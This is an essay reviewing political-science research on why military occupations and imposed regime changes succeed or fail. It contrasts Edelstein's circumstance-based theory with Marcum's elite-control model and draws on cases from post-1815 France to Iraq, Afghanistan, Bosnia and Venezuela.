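# When military occupations and foreign-imposed regimes succeed or fail

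## What counts as an occupation and an imposed regime change

A military occupation is the temporary control of a territory by a foreign state that claims no permanent sovereignty over it. In an imposed regime change, one state removes another's leader or government by invasion, threat or covert action. The United States did both in Japan after the Second World War, but states have often done one without the other. Political scientists have compiled lists of such cases going back to the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to study which interventions achieved their purpose, how long they took, and what happened to the countries afterward.

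Much of this research followed the US invasion of Iraq in March 2003. A few weeks before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that an occupation would need several hundred thousand troops. The Defense Department's civilian leaders publicly disagreed within two days. Neither side had much research to draw on. In *Occupational Hazards*, the political scientist David Edelstein (2004) found almost no academic work on why occupations succeed or fail, so he set out to list the cases. He first defined what counted as an occupation. He then went through the aftermath of every war since 1815 in a standard catalog of wars, and searched the historical record for occupations that had not followed a war.

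### Occupation and its neighbors

Under Edelstein's definition, given above, an occupier must intend from the start to leave and hand control back to a local government. It need not name a date for leaving or hold the whole country. After the First World War, for example, the Allies occupied only Istanbul and its surroundings.

Annexation permanently makes territory part of the conqueror's state. After the war of 1870–71, Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, but it occupied six other French departments only until France had paid war reparations.

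Colonialism is harder to distinguish from occupation, because a colonial power may say that it will leave one day. The difference is that it is willing to stay indefinitely, as Britain was in India. France governed Syria and Lebanon after the First World War under League of Nations mandates that were supposed to end in independence. Edelstein still leaves them off the list of occupations, citing evidence that the French saw their presence as more permanent than temporary.

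Brief interventions, in which foreign troops take little political control, are at the other end. Edelstein does not count the 1989 US invasion of Panama as an occupation, based on how long the troops stayed and how much they controlled.

Intentions are hard to code because governments disguise them, change them and disagree about them. US leaders argued intensely about whether to annex the Philippines after the Spanish-American War of 1898. Edelstein counts the Philippines as an occupation because Washington grew steadily less willing to stay after fighting Filipino insurgents; by 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt was calling the islands "our heel of Achilles". But Spain had ceded the islands to the United States by treaty, and a stricter reader could fairly call what followed colonial rule. Edelstein leaves out the Soviet Union's hold on Central and Eastern Europe after 1945 because Moscow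 kept so much control for so long that the occupation had no clear end date other than 1989.

The most surprising omission from Edelstein's list is Germany's control of France in the Second World War, which almost everyone calls an occupation. Edelstein excludes it because Germany meant to keep control of France, and its rule looks temporary only in hindsight, because Germany lost. International lawyers would include it because, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Occupied territory*, the Hague Regulations of 1907 treat territory as occupied when a hostile army actually has authority over it, whatever that army's government plans to do next. The law does, like Edelstein, distinguish occupation from annexation. The International Committee of the Red Cross says occupation law began from the premise that the situation was temporary and transferred no sovereignty. But lawyers use that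 premise to limit what the occupier may claim, whereas Edelstein uses it to decide which cases to include.

He narrows the list further, to two kinds of occupation, by excluding three others. He leaves out United Nations administrations because local people often welcome them and because many states share the burden, which eases the pressure on each to withdraw. He also leaves out what he calls collateral occupations, which hold territory as security for a debt (the six French departments are his example), and caretaker occupations, which hold it until someone decides its future, as Britain did in Eritrea after the Second World War.

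A security occupation aims only to stop the territory from becoming a threat to the occupier or a source of trouble in its region. One example is the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, in western Germany, after the First World War. Its main purpose was to keep Germany from becoming powerful again, and none of the occupying powers ended up trying to install a particular government there. A comprehensive occupation has the same purpose but also aims to build a political system and a working economy. Japan and Germany after 1945 are the standard cases. In Japan the United States began with 450,000 troops and stayed almost seven years.

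Edelstein argues that great powers undertake comprehensive occupations when a rebuilt country would serve their security, and that they care more that the new government is harmless to them than that it is democratic. He treats the two kinds of occupation as points on a scale of ambition, and compares seven security occupations with seventeen comprehensive ones to test whether modest aims are easier to achieve.

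### Imposed regime change

The formal definition of an imposed regime change comes from Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's article *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), which the political scientist Mark Peceny reviewed in *Article Review 26* (2014). A case has to meet three conditions. The effective leader of a state, meaning whoever actually holds power, must lose office through force or coercion. The government of another state must be responsible. And the target must remain "formally sovereign afterward", which rules out annexation. Downes and Monten found 107 cases. The earliest is from 1821, when Austria drove a revolutionary government from power in the Two Sicilies, a kingdom in southern Italy, and the latest is the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003.

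Those conditions don't require foreign troops to stay, or even to arrive. They can cover the coups against Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran in 1953, Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala in 1954 and Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973, in all of which the United States was covertly involved. A state can also try to frighten a foreign leader out of office, which Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke discuss in an essay that Other News reposted as *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*. The two definitions can classify the same event differently. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and brought down its ruler, Manuel Noriega, it imposed a regime change but, by Edelstein's test, did not occupy the country. The Rhineland is the reverse case, an occupation whose purpose was not to put anyone in power. In Iraq in 2003, the United States both imposed a regime change and occupied the country.

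Downes later sorted the cases into three types, based on what the intervening state put in place of the old government. His book *Catastrophic Success* covers about 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, and Ray summarizes the three types in a short review of the book.

- **Leadership regime change** replaces only the ruler. During the War of the Pacific (1879–84) Chile went through three Peruvian presidents in search of one who would make peace on its terms.
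- **Institutional regime change** removes the ruler and builds new institutions as well, as the Western Allies did in West Germany.
- **Restoration regime change** returns an earlier government to power, as in Norway in 1945 or in Haiti in 1994, when US intervention brought back the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide.

In a 2011 essay, which the site Artepolitica reposted, Downes wrote that restorations made up about a fifth of the cases. The restored government need not be democratic. In 1821, Austria put an absolute monarch back in charge of the Two Sicilies.

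Some writers argue that replacing a country's leader is not enough to count as regime change. In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. An explainer in Fortune (2026) argued that this was not yet regime change, because the term properly means an attempt to transform how a country is governed and not just who governs it. Corrales (2026) similarly wrote in *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* that the United States had "removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship". Even Downes, in comments included in Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), conceded that it might prove more a decapitation than a full-scale regime change.

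The disagreement is mostly about how to define regime change. In his 2011 essay, Downes required only that a state remove another state's leader by force or threat and bring a different one to power. Venezuela qualifies under that definition, as a leadership change. Reserving the term for deeper transformations leaves a much shorter list, made up mostly of institutional changes. One clear advantage of the broader definition is that it lets scholars compare shallow cases with deep ones.

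Any rate of success or failure depends partly on which cases a study counts. Peceny points out that Downes and Monten count only cases in which a foreign power removed an incumbent. That excludes El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an allied government to liberalize without deposing its leader, and Bosnia, where foreign powers intervened to settle a civil war. It also excludes failed attempts, such as US support for the rebel movement UNITA in Angola. Other scholars have drawn the boundary differently. Melissa Willard-Foster's *Toppling Foreign Governments* analyzes 133 regime changes, while Edelstein's list of occupations grew from 24 finished cases in his article to 26 in his book *Occupational Hazards* (2011).

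### What counts as success

Scholars of regime change tend to record particular outcomes, such as whether a civil war broke out, whether the new ruler lost office by force, whether the two states later came into conflict, and whether the country became a democracy, rather than judge overall success. Edelstein does try to judge each occupation as a whole, by whether the occupier secured its interests for long enough to justify the money and effort it spent.

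Edelstein therefore judges success from the occupier's standpoint. An occupation that left behind a stable and friendly dictatorship could count as a success, though the people living under that dictatorship might call it a failure. He defends this choice by arguing that occupiers seek security, so judging them on democracy or economic growth, as studies of "nation building" do, treats one possible means to security as the goal.

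Judging success is hard even from one side's point of view. Most occupations achieve some of their aims and miss others, so a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Occupiers also tend to leave only once things are calm enough for them to claim some success, so judging an occupation only by the state of the country on the day they leave would be too generous. Edelstein therefore weighs achievements against costs. The direct costs are the money spent on troops and administrators and the lives lost to resistance. An occupation can also have indirect costs. For example, holding the Philippines gave the United States a base in the Pacific but also fed a rivalry with Japan. Nobody has a good way to measure indirect costs, so Edelstein uses two rough indicators, the length of the occupation and the approximate number of troops.

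An occupier's goals can also change during an occupation. At the end of the Second World War, the United States leaned toward limiting the industrial power of Germany and Japan, but once the Cold War had begun, it encouraged them to industrialize. A booming Japanese steel industry would have been a worrying result in 1945, but a few years later it was a goal. Edelstein gives occupiers some credit for reaching lesser goals after they have dropped their first ones. That seems fair, but it means an occupier can be rated more successful by adopting easier goals.

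Whether an intervention counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. Edelstein does not count short-term stability as success, because the occupier's interests must still be safe well after its troops have left, so the 24 cases exclude four occupations that were still running in 2004: Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Venezuela raises the same difficulty. On the day of Maduro's capture, Berg's *Maduro Captured* (2026) called it a significant tactical victory and added that only time would show whether it brought lasting gains. Half a year later, MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that Rodríguez's 180-day mandate was running out with no clear successor arrangement, and that a twin earthquake had killed more than 2,500 people. Waiting gives scholars more evidence, but it also allows events unrelated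 to the intervention to affect the outcome. If the Venezuelan government were to fall after the earthquake, scholars would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the raid and how much to the earthquake.

Edelstein rates each occupation as a success, a failure or mixed. He admits that these ratings are "inherently subjective", but believes that reclassifying a few marginal cases would not change his conclusions. Reclassifying one of the 24 cases changes a category's share by about four percentage points.

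### Four statistical terms

Arguments about these lists rely on a few statistical ideas, all of which can be illustrated with one invented example. Suppose that over the past century foreign navies have overthrown the rulers of forty small island states, and that ten of those states had a civil war within a decade.

The **base rate** is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given outcome. Here it is ten in forty, or 25 percent. Someone who knows nothing else about the forty-first island can sensibly use that as a first guess.

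A **predicted probability** is a statistical model's estimate of the chance of an outcome when one factor is set to a chosen value and the others are held fixed. A model fitted to the islands might put the chance of civil war at 35 percent for a poor island and 15 percent for a rich one of the same size. These figures are estimates, not the observed shares of islands that had civil wars.

A **selection effect** is a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not a random sample. If navies mostly attack islands that are already close to civil war, the attacked islands will have more wars than the rest even if the attacks do no harm.

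Peceny describes a real version of this problem. When attempts to impose democracy fail, the cause may be what the intervening states did, or those states may have picked difficult countries. One remedy, which Downes and Monten use, is matching, which means comparing each country that had an intervention with similar countries that had none. The countries might be similar in income, for instance. Matching can correct only for recorded differences.

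A **natural experiment** avoids that weakness because circumstances assign the treatment almost at random. Suppose a fleet sails for two nearly identical islands and a storm happens to drive it ashore on the eastern one. A researcher who later finds more unrest there than on the western island has good reason to attribute the difference to the invasion, because the storm determined which island was invaded.

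## The view that circumstances decide: need, shared threat and a promised exit

Edelstein rated seven of 24 occupations as successes, four as mixed and 13 as failures. The longer list in his later book still has only seven successes. He attributes most of this record to circumstances that an occupier can do little to change once it has arrived.

### Why occupiers run short of time

An occupier can't reach its goals quickly. A comprehensive occupation has to build a government and an economy, and even a security occupation has to last until the occupier can trust the country's next leaders not to become a threat. American officials expected the occupation of Japan to last two or three years, but it lasted almost seven.

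But people generally want to govern themselves, and they lose patience with foreign troops. Edelstein thinks even a small nationalist minority can make an occupation too expensive to continue. The occupier's own citizens, meanwhile, are paying for it. Great powers often become occupiers because winning a war has left them in charge of a country, and they soon want to leave unless that country matters to their security and they can see progress. The occupier therefore needs more time just as both populations become less willing to give it.

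Edelstein proposes three conditions that would explain why some occupiers are willing to spend the money needed and why some populations accept them: the population needs help to rebuild, the occupier and the population fear the same outside threat, and people believe the occupier's promise to leave. Supplying food, keeping order and not abusing people all help too, but he argues that they don't explain much because they leave both questions open. He rated all 24 cases on each of the three conditions.

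| Condition | Cases | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help wanted | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Help partly wanted | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Help not wanted | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal threat | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible promise | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

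Success was more common where each condition held, though the groups are too small for the usual tests of statistical significance.

### A population that needs help

Heavy destruction in war can help an occupier. It discredits the old government and makes foreign help look like a necessary evil. It can also keep the occupier committed, since a ruined country may become dangerous again if nobody rebuilds it.

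Edelstein illustrates this with Japan and South Korea, both of which US troops occupied in 1945. Japan was defeated and in ruins. Most Japanese accepted the Americans, who reduced opposition further by keeping the emperor as a symbolic leader. Korea had suffered relatively little damage in the war, and after decades of Japanese colonial rule, Koreans wanted independence. Few political parties in the south saw another foreign army as the way to get it. The occupation authorities made things worse by backing almost any group that opposed communism, whether or not it had popular support. By the time they handed over power in August 1948, they had alienated even the new president, the conservative Syngman Rhee. Edelstein rates the occupation of Japan a success. He rates South Korea's mixed, because the US–South Korean alliance became firm only after the Korean War of 1950–53.

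Comparing Japan with South Korea doesn't isolate the effect of needing help. The United States sent only about 25,000 troops to South Korea, far fewer than to Japan, and it stayed in Japan more than twice as long. Japan also had an industrial economy to rebuild. It paid twice as much toward the costs of the occupation as it received in American aid, which made a long stay easier for the United States to accept. Edelstein acknowledges that occupations are easier when a country needs help but has resources of its own.

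This condition implies, as he says himself, that an occupier's chances depend partly on how it fought the war. A victory that leaves much of the old regime's support in place makes the occupation harder, and he thought this had happened in Iraq.

### A threat that both sides fear

An outside threat gives local people a reason to tolerate foreign troops and the occupier a reason to keep paying for them. In West Germany and Japan, the threat was the Soviet Union. John McCloy, who headed the US administration in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that Americans could "do no wrong" in Berlin, where the danger was closest, but that Germans elsewhere tended to criticize them. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, was skeptical of the Americans' democratic reforms and anxious for the occupation to end, but he was grateful to them for keeping Soviet forces out of the northern island of Hokkaido.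 Edelstein adds that Stalin had probably already given up on Japan, so a threat can help an occupier even if both sides overestimate it.

The occupier and the occupied population have to agree on what the threat is. Britain feared that France would take control of the Suez Canal, but Egyptians wanted to be free of every European power, so British protection was worth little to them. An occupier may also lose interest if the threat fades. The United States occupied Haiti in 1915 partly out of fear of Germany. It left in 1934, when it no longer saw a strategic reason to stay and conditions in Haiti seemed to be getting worse.

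Danger from inside the country tends to have the opposite effect. When rival groups threaten one another, an occupier that protects one becomes an obstacle to another. Some groups may want to break away, or to join a neighboring state that claims them as its own people, and will resent any effort to hold the country together. Edelstein thinks such an occupation can succeed only if the groups want to stay in one country under foreign protection and the occupier believes that a breakup would endanger its own security. Of the six occupations with an internal threat, five failed and one, British rule in Palestine, had mixed results.

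By contrast, none of the seven occupations with a shared external threat failed. This is the strongest pattern in his data, but the seven had much else in common. All were Allied occupations that grew out of the Second World War and began between 1943 and 1945, and the United States, then at the height of its economic power, was an occupier in every case except North Korea. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, found no significant effect of threat in a much larger set of occupations.

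Austria offers a partial check on Edelstein's theory, because the Soviet Union occupied the east from 1945 to 1955 while the Western powers occupied the rest. Edelstein judges that both parts needed help, but he finds a shared threat and a credible promise to leave only in the west. He rates the Western occupation a success and the Soviet one a failure, as his theory predicts. But both occupations ended with the same treaty, which made Austria neutral, so neither side gained an ally. The West did better largely because Austrians rejected communism and built a liberal democracy.

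The cluster of cases from the 1940s also distorts the comparison between comprehensive occupations and the less ambitious security occupations. Nine of the seventeen comprehensive occupations at least partly succeeded, compared with two of the seven security occupations, and Edelstein suggests that greater ambition may improve the odds. But eight of the seventeen comprehensive occupations began between 1943 and 1945. Of the other nine, none succeeded and two had mixed results, which is no better than the record of the security occupations.

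### A believable promise to leave

Even people who accept an occupation want to know that it will end. But an occupier in firm control can break its word with few consequences, so people have reason to doubt its promises to leave. Edelstein considers four ways of making those promises more believable.

The simplest way to promise an exit is to set a deadline. A deadline achieves nothing if people don't believe it, and if they do, the occupier's opponents can wait until the troops have gone. The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, gave the international force there twelve months. According to one assessment that Edelstein cites, this schedule encouraged the former enemies to prepare for the next battle.

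An occupier can govern through local officials, as the United States did in Japan, or directly, as it did in its zone of Germany. Both occupations succeeded, so Edelstein doubts that the choice matters much. Governing through local officials gives people more confidence that they will eventually run their own country, but the officials can look like puppets. Smedley Butler, a US Marine officer in Haiti, described an election there in which nobody liked the Americans' candidate. The organizers found 400 people who would vote for him, announced the opening of the polls five minutes in advance, and closed them about two hours later, when the 400 had voted.

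A third approach is to share the occupation with other countries, which are unlikely to help one of their number build an empire. Four of the nine multilateral occupations succeeded, compared with three of the other fifteen. But partners have different aims. In the Rhineland, France mainly wanted to keep Germany from becoming a threat again, Britain worried as much about French ambitions as about German ones, and the United States wanted to withdraw. The occupation ended before its planned fifteen years were up and did little for anyone's long-term security.

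Edelstein prefers that the occupier return power in stages, with no fixed date, as long as the population cooperates. As the Allies advanced north through Italy after 1943, they gave Italians more control of the south, which showed people farther north what they could expect. This approach requires trust on both sides, and an occupier can lose the population's trust by putting its own strategic interests first. Until 1947, many Japanese leftists and liberals regarded the Americans as liberators. Then, with the Cold War under way, Washington largely abandoned its original program to democratize and demilitarize Japan and began purging communist officials, and many Japanese became disillusioned.

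No occupation succeeded where Edelstein judged that the promise to leave wasn't credible. But his three conditions can't explain every outcome. He gave the occupations of France after 1815 and the Rhineland after 1918 the same ratings: the population wanted help, there was no shared threat, and the promise to leave was highly credible. Yet the occupation of France succeeded and that of the Rhineland failed. He attributes the Rhineland failure to quarrels among the occupiers.

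He also concedes that the conditions are partly a result of success. When an occupation goes well, people are more likely to think they need it and to believe what the occupier tells them. That makes it hard to rate the conditions independently of the outcome, especially for a researcher who already knows how each occupation ended.

### Leaving early or staying on

When the three conditions are missing, an occupier faces what Edelstein calls "the occupation dilemma" on the blog The Page 99 Test (2014). It can leave before its interests are safe and risk having to return, or it can continue an occupation that is getting worse.

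The United States occupied Cuba in 1898, after defeating Spain, with about 45,000 troops. Congress had already ruled out annexation, and many Cubans, who had expected Spain's defeat to bring independence, opposed the occupation. American troops left early, in 1902, but only after Washington had secured the Platt Amendment, which gave it a broad right to intervene again. Salvador Cisneros Betancourt, a former provisional president of Cuba, protested that the amendment would rob Cubans of the independence for which they had sacrificed so much.

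The amendment also gave election losers a reason to cause trouble. After the Moderate Party swept the elections of 1905, dissatisfied Liberals stirred up disorder to bring the Americans back. About 6,000 US troops occupied Cuba from 1906 to 1909, and the United States intervened again in 1912 and 1917. Edelstein counts both the first occupation and that of 1906 to 1909 as failures.

Britain invaded Egypt in 1882 intending to leave soon. By one count, its government announced that intention nearly 120 times over the next 25 years, but Britain did not fully leave until 1954. Egyptian nationalism grew stronger the longer the British stayed, and they responded by tightening their control and even limiting higher education.

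The historian Niall Ferguson nevertheless considers the British occupation of Egypt a success, because Britain kept its access to the Suez Canal and, he thinks, improved Egyptians' lives. Edelstein replies that Britain might have kept that access anyway, and that the occupation was far longer and costlier than any British leader had expected. They disagree mainly about whether an occupier deserves credit for gains it can keep only by staying. It doesn't if the aim is a stable arrangement that lasts without foreign troops.

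In 2004, Edelstein thought the record did not clearly favor either staying or leaving, and he suggested that the United States might do better to persevere in Iraq. He was more inclined toward leaving by the time of *Exit Lessons* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009), which surveyed nearly two dozen major military interventions since the Second World War. He found that only about a third ended in effective exits, all of them after the intervening state had met its goals. The manner of leaving made little difference. He concluded that an intervening state with no plausible strategy for victory should leave sooner rather than later.

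### Whether longer occupations do better

Edelstein argues that occupations "usually succeed only if they are lengthy". The dates in his appendix allow a rough check. Subtracting the first year from the last gives a median of 7 years for the seven successes (3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 10 and 27) and 12 years for the thirteen failures (3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 18, 19, 36, 47 and 72). The 36-year failure is Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, which had not ended when he rated it and is counted here up to 2003.

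Six of the fourteen occupations that lasted ten years or less succeeded. Only one of the ten longer occupations did, the American occupation of the Ryukyus (the Japanese island chain that includes Okinawa). Marcum also found that longer occupations were slightly less successful.

These figures don't show that staying longer causes failure. Occupiers may stay because things are going badly, as Britain did in Egypt. Edelstein also counts length against an occupation when he rates it, so a long one must achieve more to be rated a success. His claim about time is still plausible if "lengthy" means a few years, since every success took at least three. But length alone isn't enough. The United States occupied Haiti for nineteen years and left it as unstable as before.

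### The four unfinished occupations

Edelstein saw internal threats in all four occupations still under way in 2004: Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He expected occupations that faced both internal and external threats, such as those in Bosnia and Iraq, to be more likely to fail. He also thought the occupation of Iraq was doing badly on all three of his conditions.

American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011. In 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State seized much of the country's north and west as Iraqi army units collapsed, and US forces returned, much as they had to Cuba in 1906. In *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, written while US troops were still fighting in Afghanistan, Lake saw nothing resembling stable statehood in Iraq or Afghanistan.

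The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and the last US troops left on August 30. According to New Lines Magazine's *How America Lost Afghanistan*, the war cost the United States more than a trillion dollars and killed more than 170,000 Afghans. The article blames foreign occupation and ethnic divisions, which fits Edelstein's theory, but it also blames Washington's uncertain aims and frequent changes of strategy, which were choices rather than circumstances. The design of the local armies was also a choice. According to *Why the Afghan and Iraqi Armies Collapsed*, both new forces adopted almost all the features of Western militaries, and Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, later admitted that the Americans had too often built the Afghan army "in our own image".

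Bosnia and Kosovo have turned out better. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, while NATO troops were still there. Bosnia has not gone back to war, but foreign troops have never left. The Dayton agreement promised a one-year deployment, but almost 31 years later, in October 2026, the UN Security Council extended the current European Union-led force for another twelve months (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia*, 2026).

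The country's politics remain fragile. An international official called the High Representative has executive powers there. Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reports that the High Representative's office says the authorities in Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country, are moving toward separation. The Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) reports that the last High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration. By the end of October, the governments that choose the High Representative had not agreed on a successor, and Russia wanted the office closed.

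Bosnia has been at peace for three decades, so it is hard to call the occupation a failure. But Edelstein's test is whether an occupier's interests stay safe long after its troops leave, and that test cannot be applied yet. He rated the promise to leave Bosnia as highly credible because many countries shared the occupation. Sharing the burden also reduces the pressure on each country to withdraw, so it may have made the promise less credible than he thought.

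## The view that control of local elites decides

Marcum starts with the successful Allied occupation of France after 1815, which Edelstein's three conditions can't fully explain. The Allies and the French shared no outside enemy, and the occupying army avoided coercion, yet the French government met heavy demands. Marcum argues that it did so because the Allies kept up the pressure on French politicians.

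In 1816, the French prime minister, the Duke of Richelieu, faced a huge budget deficit, largely because France had to pay an indemnity and the costs of the occupying army. He asked the Allies to make the army smaller. The Duke of Wellington saw that this would help Richelieu politically, but the Allies refused while the existing Chamber, the elected house of parliament, remained in office and obstructed the payments. Richelieu gave in and dissolved the Chamber.

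### Why local politicians resist

Marcum concentrates on the occupied country's politicians, whom he calls the occupied elite, because they must sign the treaty, pass the law or give up the province. Most scholars of occupation instead treat the country as a single actor or concentrate on its population. Marcum borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which one party (the principal, here the occupier) depends on another (the agent, here the elite) to do a job, and the agent has its own interests and knows things that the principal doesn't.

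The local elite loses what the occupier gains. Politicians who comply may have to surrender territory, revenue or the institutions that keep them in power, and must do so publicly. Their rivals at home can denounce them as collaborators, meaning people who govern or police for the occupier, and their allies abroad may stop trusting them. Marcum assumes that every occupied elite would prefer not to comply, but that some are much more hostile than others. The occupier can't tell in advance how hostile a particular elite is.

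Politicians can also hide how hostile they are. They may exaggerate their country's weakness to get lower reparations or more aid, or stall in the hope that the occupier will tire of the expense. They may point to an enemy both sides fear and argue that an ally deserves better terms. Edelstein treats a shared threat as a reason to cooperate, but in Marcum's model the elite can also use it to bargain.

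### Dominating, accommodating and dictating

Marcum describes three strategies for controlling an elite. They differ in how much authority the occupier leaves to local politicians and in whether it influences them with threats, rewards or both.

A **dominating** occupier expects the local elite to betray it, so it makes nearly all important decisions itself and relies on threats. When Germany occupied Crimea in the Second World War, its army let the Tatars form committees but gave them no say over political affairs. Such an occupier never finds out who would have cooperated. It has to keep devoting resources to control, and when it leaves, local politicians have little reason to preserve what it imposed.

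An **accommodating** occupier expects to win the elite over, so it hands back much of the authority and offers concessions without making threats. The elite can accept the concessions and pursue its own aims, and by the time the occupier realizes this, the occupation has become much more expensive. In 1864, the French emperor Napoleon III gave Maximilian, the new emperor of Mexico, a large share of political authority, expecting him to further French interests. Marcum thinks the United States made the same mistake with President Hamid Karzai in Afghanistan.

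An occupier that **dictates** gives the elite a specific order and some freedom in how to carry it out. It rewards compliance with concessions and punishes refusal with growing pressure, up to removal from office. Moderately hostile politicians will complain but comply to keep their positions, while the most hostile will refuse or stall. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because different types of people reveal their type by choosing differently. The occupier can then replace those who refused.

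Marcum therefore wants the date of departure to depend on what the politicians do, whereas Edelstein wants the occupier to reassure the population by promising to leave. Marcum also thinks it is pointless to threaten an uncooperative government with early withdrawal, since that is what it wants, and that the occupier should threaten the politicians' jobs instead.

Marcum applies the model at length to Japan, where Edelstein attributes the occupation's success to the country's ruin and its fear of the Soviet Union. He argues that Japanese leaders resisted the main American demands and gave way because the Americans insisted. The early postwar cabinets did not want to strip the emperor of political authority. Later, Prime Minister Yoshida opposed rearmament because he thought it unnecessary and bad for the economic recovery. Japan and the United States disagreed about who should pay for defense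 even though they had a common enemy.

### The evidence from 134 occupations

Marcum examined 90 wars between states from 1815 to 2003 and found that 37 of them led to a total of 137 occupations. Three of these occupations were still going on in 2014. He fitted his regression models to the other 134, of which 54 succeeded and 80 failed.

His list is much longer than Edelstein's, partly because he doesn't require that the occupier intended to leave. It includes Germany's control of France in the Second World War. He also divides some occupations by territory, so the US war with Mexico in the 1840s produces four cases. But he leaves out occupations that did not follow an interstate war, such as the American one in Haiti.

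The two scholars also define success differently. Marcum counts an occupation as a success if the occupier had secured a commitment to its original main goals by the time the occupation ended. He treats partial compliance as failure and doesn't judge whether the gains lasted, although he reports that all of them survived for at least a year. By this standard, the first US occupation of Cuba and the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria were successes, while Edelstein rates both as failures. Marcum also counts the German occupation of Luxembourg as a success, even though it ended in 1942 when Germany annexed the country.

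The table gives the main predicted probabilities of success from his regressions.

| Factor | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating instead of dominating | 28% | 61% |
| Insurgency | 45% | 17% |
| Coercion of civilians | 50% | 33% |
| Democratic occupier | 36% | 51% |
| Charging for the occupation's costs without also stripping resources | 37% | 52% |
| Long occupation (97 months instead of 25) | 44% | 40% |

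Dictating makes the largest difference. Occupiers who accommodated elites did no better than those who dominated them. The theory also predicts that ambitious aims, such as taking territory or imposing a new regime, make the elite less willing to comply and failure more likely, but Marcum found no significant effect. He suggests that a well-chosen strategy overcomes the elite's reluctance, but the same result would appear if the size of the demands didn't matter much.

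The world wars complicate all of these comparisons. Half of the 80 failures were occupations by the losing side: ten by Germany and its allies in the First World War, and thirty by Germany, Italy and Japan in the Second. Nearly all of them ended because the occupier was losing the wider war, regardless of how it had treated local politicians. Excluding these occupations raises the overall success rate from 40 percent to 57 percent. Marcum accounts for the size of each occupier's armed forces but not for whether it went on to lose the wider war. If the losers were also more likely to dominate elites and brutalize civilians, some of the failures he attributes to those policies had other causes.

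Marcum's theory also implies a selection effect. He argues that occupiers choose to dominate when they expect the elite to be hostile, so if their expectations are often right, dominating occupiers had harder cases to begin with. He doesn't try to explain statistically why occupiers chose one strategy over another, and he classified the strategies himself, using histories that also describe how each occupation ended. Dictating may well help, but an occupier that switched to it would probably gain less than the full 33 percentage points.

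### How far this tests the shared-threat theory

Marcum's finding that foreign threats had no significant effect depends on how he measured them. He counted a threat if the occupier believed a rival state endangered its main interest in the territory.

Edelstein's claim is about threats that both the occupier and the local population fear. Marcum leaves out the local population's view because he considers it too hard to establish from historical records. Japan, for example, counts as a threat to the American occupation of the Philippines because American officials worried about it, whatever Filipinos thought. His definition would also include a rival that local people hoped would liberate them. If shared threats help an occupier and unshared ones hurt it, the two effects could cancel out in his data.

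His result is therefore evidence against the simpler idea that an occupier does better when it has a rival to worry about. It is little help in judging Edelstein's theory, because testing that theory would require evidence of what the occupied population feared.

### Chile in Peru, 1881–83

Chile's occupation of Peru shows how dictating is supposed to work. Chilean troops captured Lima in January 1881, during the War of the Pacific, and the Peruvian government collapsed. Chile wanted the provinces of Tarapacá, Tacna and Arica, but Peru no longer had a government that could cede them. The occupation authorities called an assembly of prominent Peruvians, which chose Francisco García Calderón as president.

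The United States then told Chile that it could demand territory only if Peru was unable to pay an indemnity. It also recognized García Calderón's government. Marcum thinks this encouraged the new president to stall. In September, Chile's president ordered Patricio Lynch, who commanded the occupation, to dissolve García Calderón's government. García Calderón still refused the terms, so Lynch arrested him and eventually forced him from office.

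Chile did not find another candidate until April 1882, when Miguel Iglesias publicly called for peace on Chile's terms and dismissed the disputed land as "a mere handful of gold". He had no sympathy for Chile, but argued that refusing to give up the land only prolonged the occupation. Lynch thought Iglesias could withstand the political damage of a settlement, and Iglesias came to power that December. An agreement in October 1883 gave Chile Tarapacá permanently and let it hold Tacna and Arica for ten years, after which a vote would decide who owned them. Chile began to withdraw its army.

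Iglesias's compliance led to his overthrow in 1885 by Andrés Cáceres, a general who had led guerrillas against the Chileans and who accused Iglesias of engineering Peru's defeat. Yet as president, Cáceres did nothing to undo the settlement. Chile never held the promised vote, and the two countries did not settle the fate of Tacna and Arica until 1929.

The sequence of order, refusal, replacement and compliance fits Marcum's model well. But Chile also had to win a guerrilla war. The last Peruvian holdouts supported Iglesias only after Chilean troops beat the main insurgent force in July 1883. The settlement probably outlasted Iglesias because Chile already held the land, and Peru would have had to fight another war to get it back. Chile's main demand also required only one agreement, whereas an occupier that wants a country governed in a particular way needs local politicians to cooperate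 for years.

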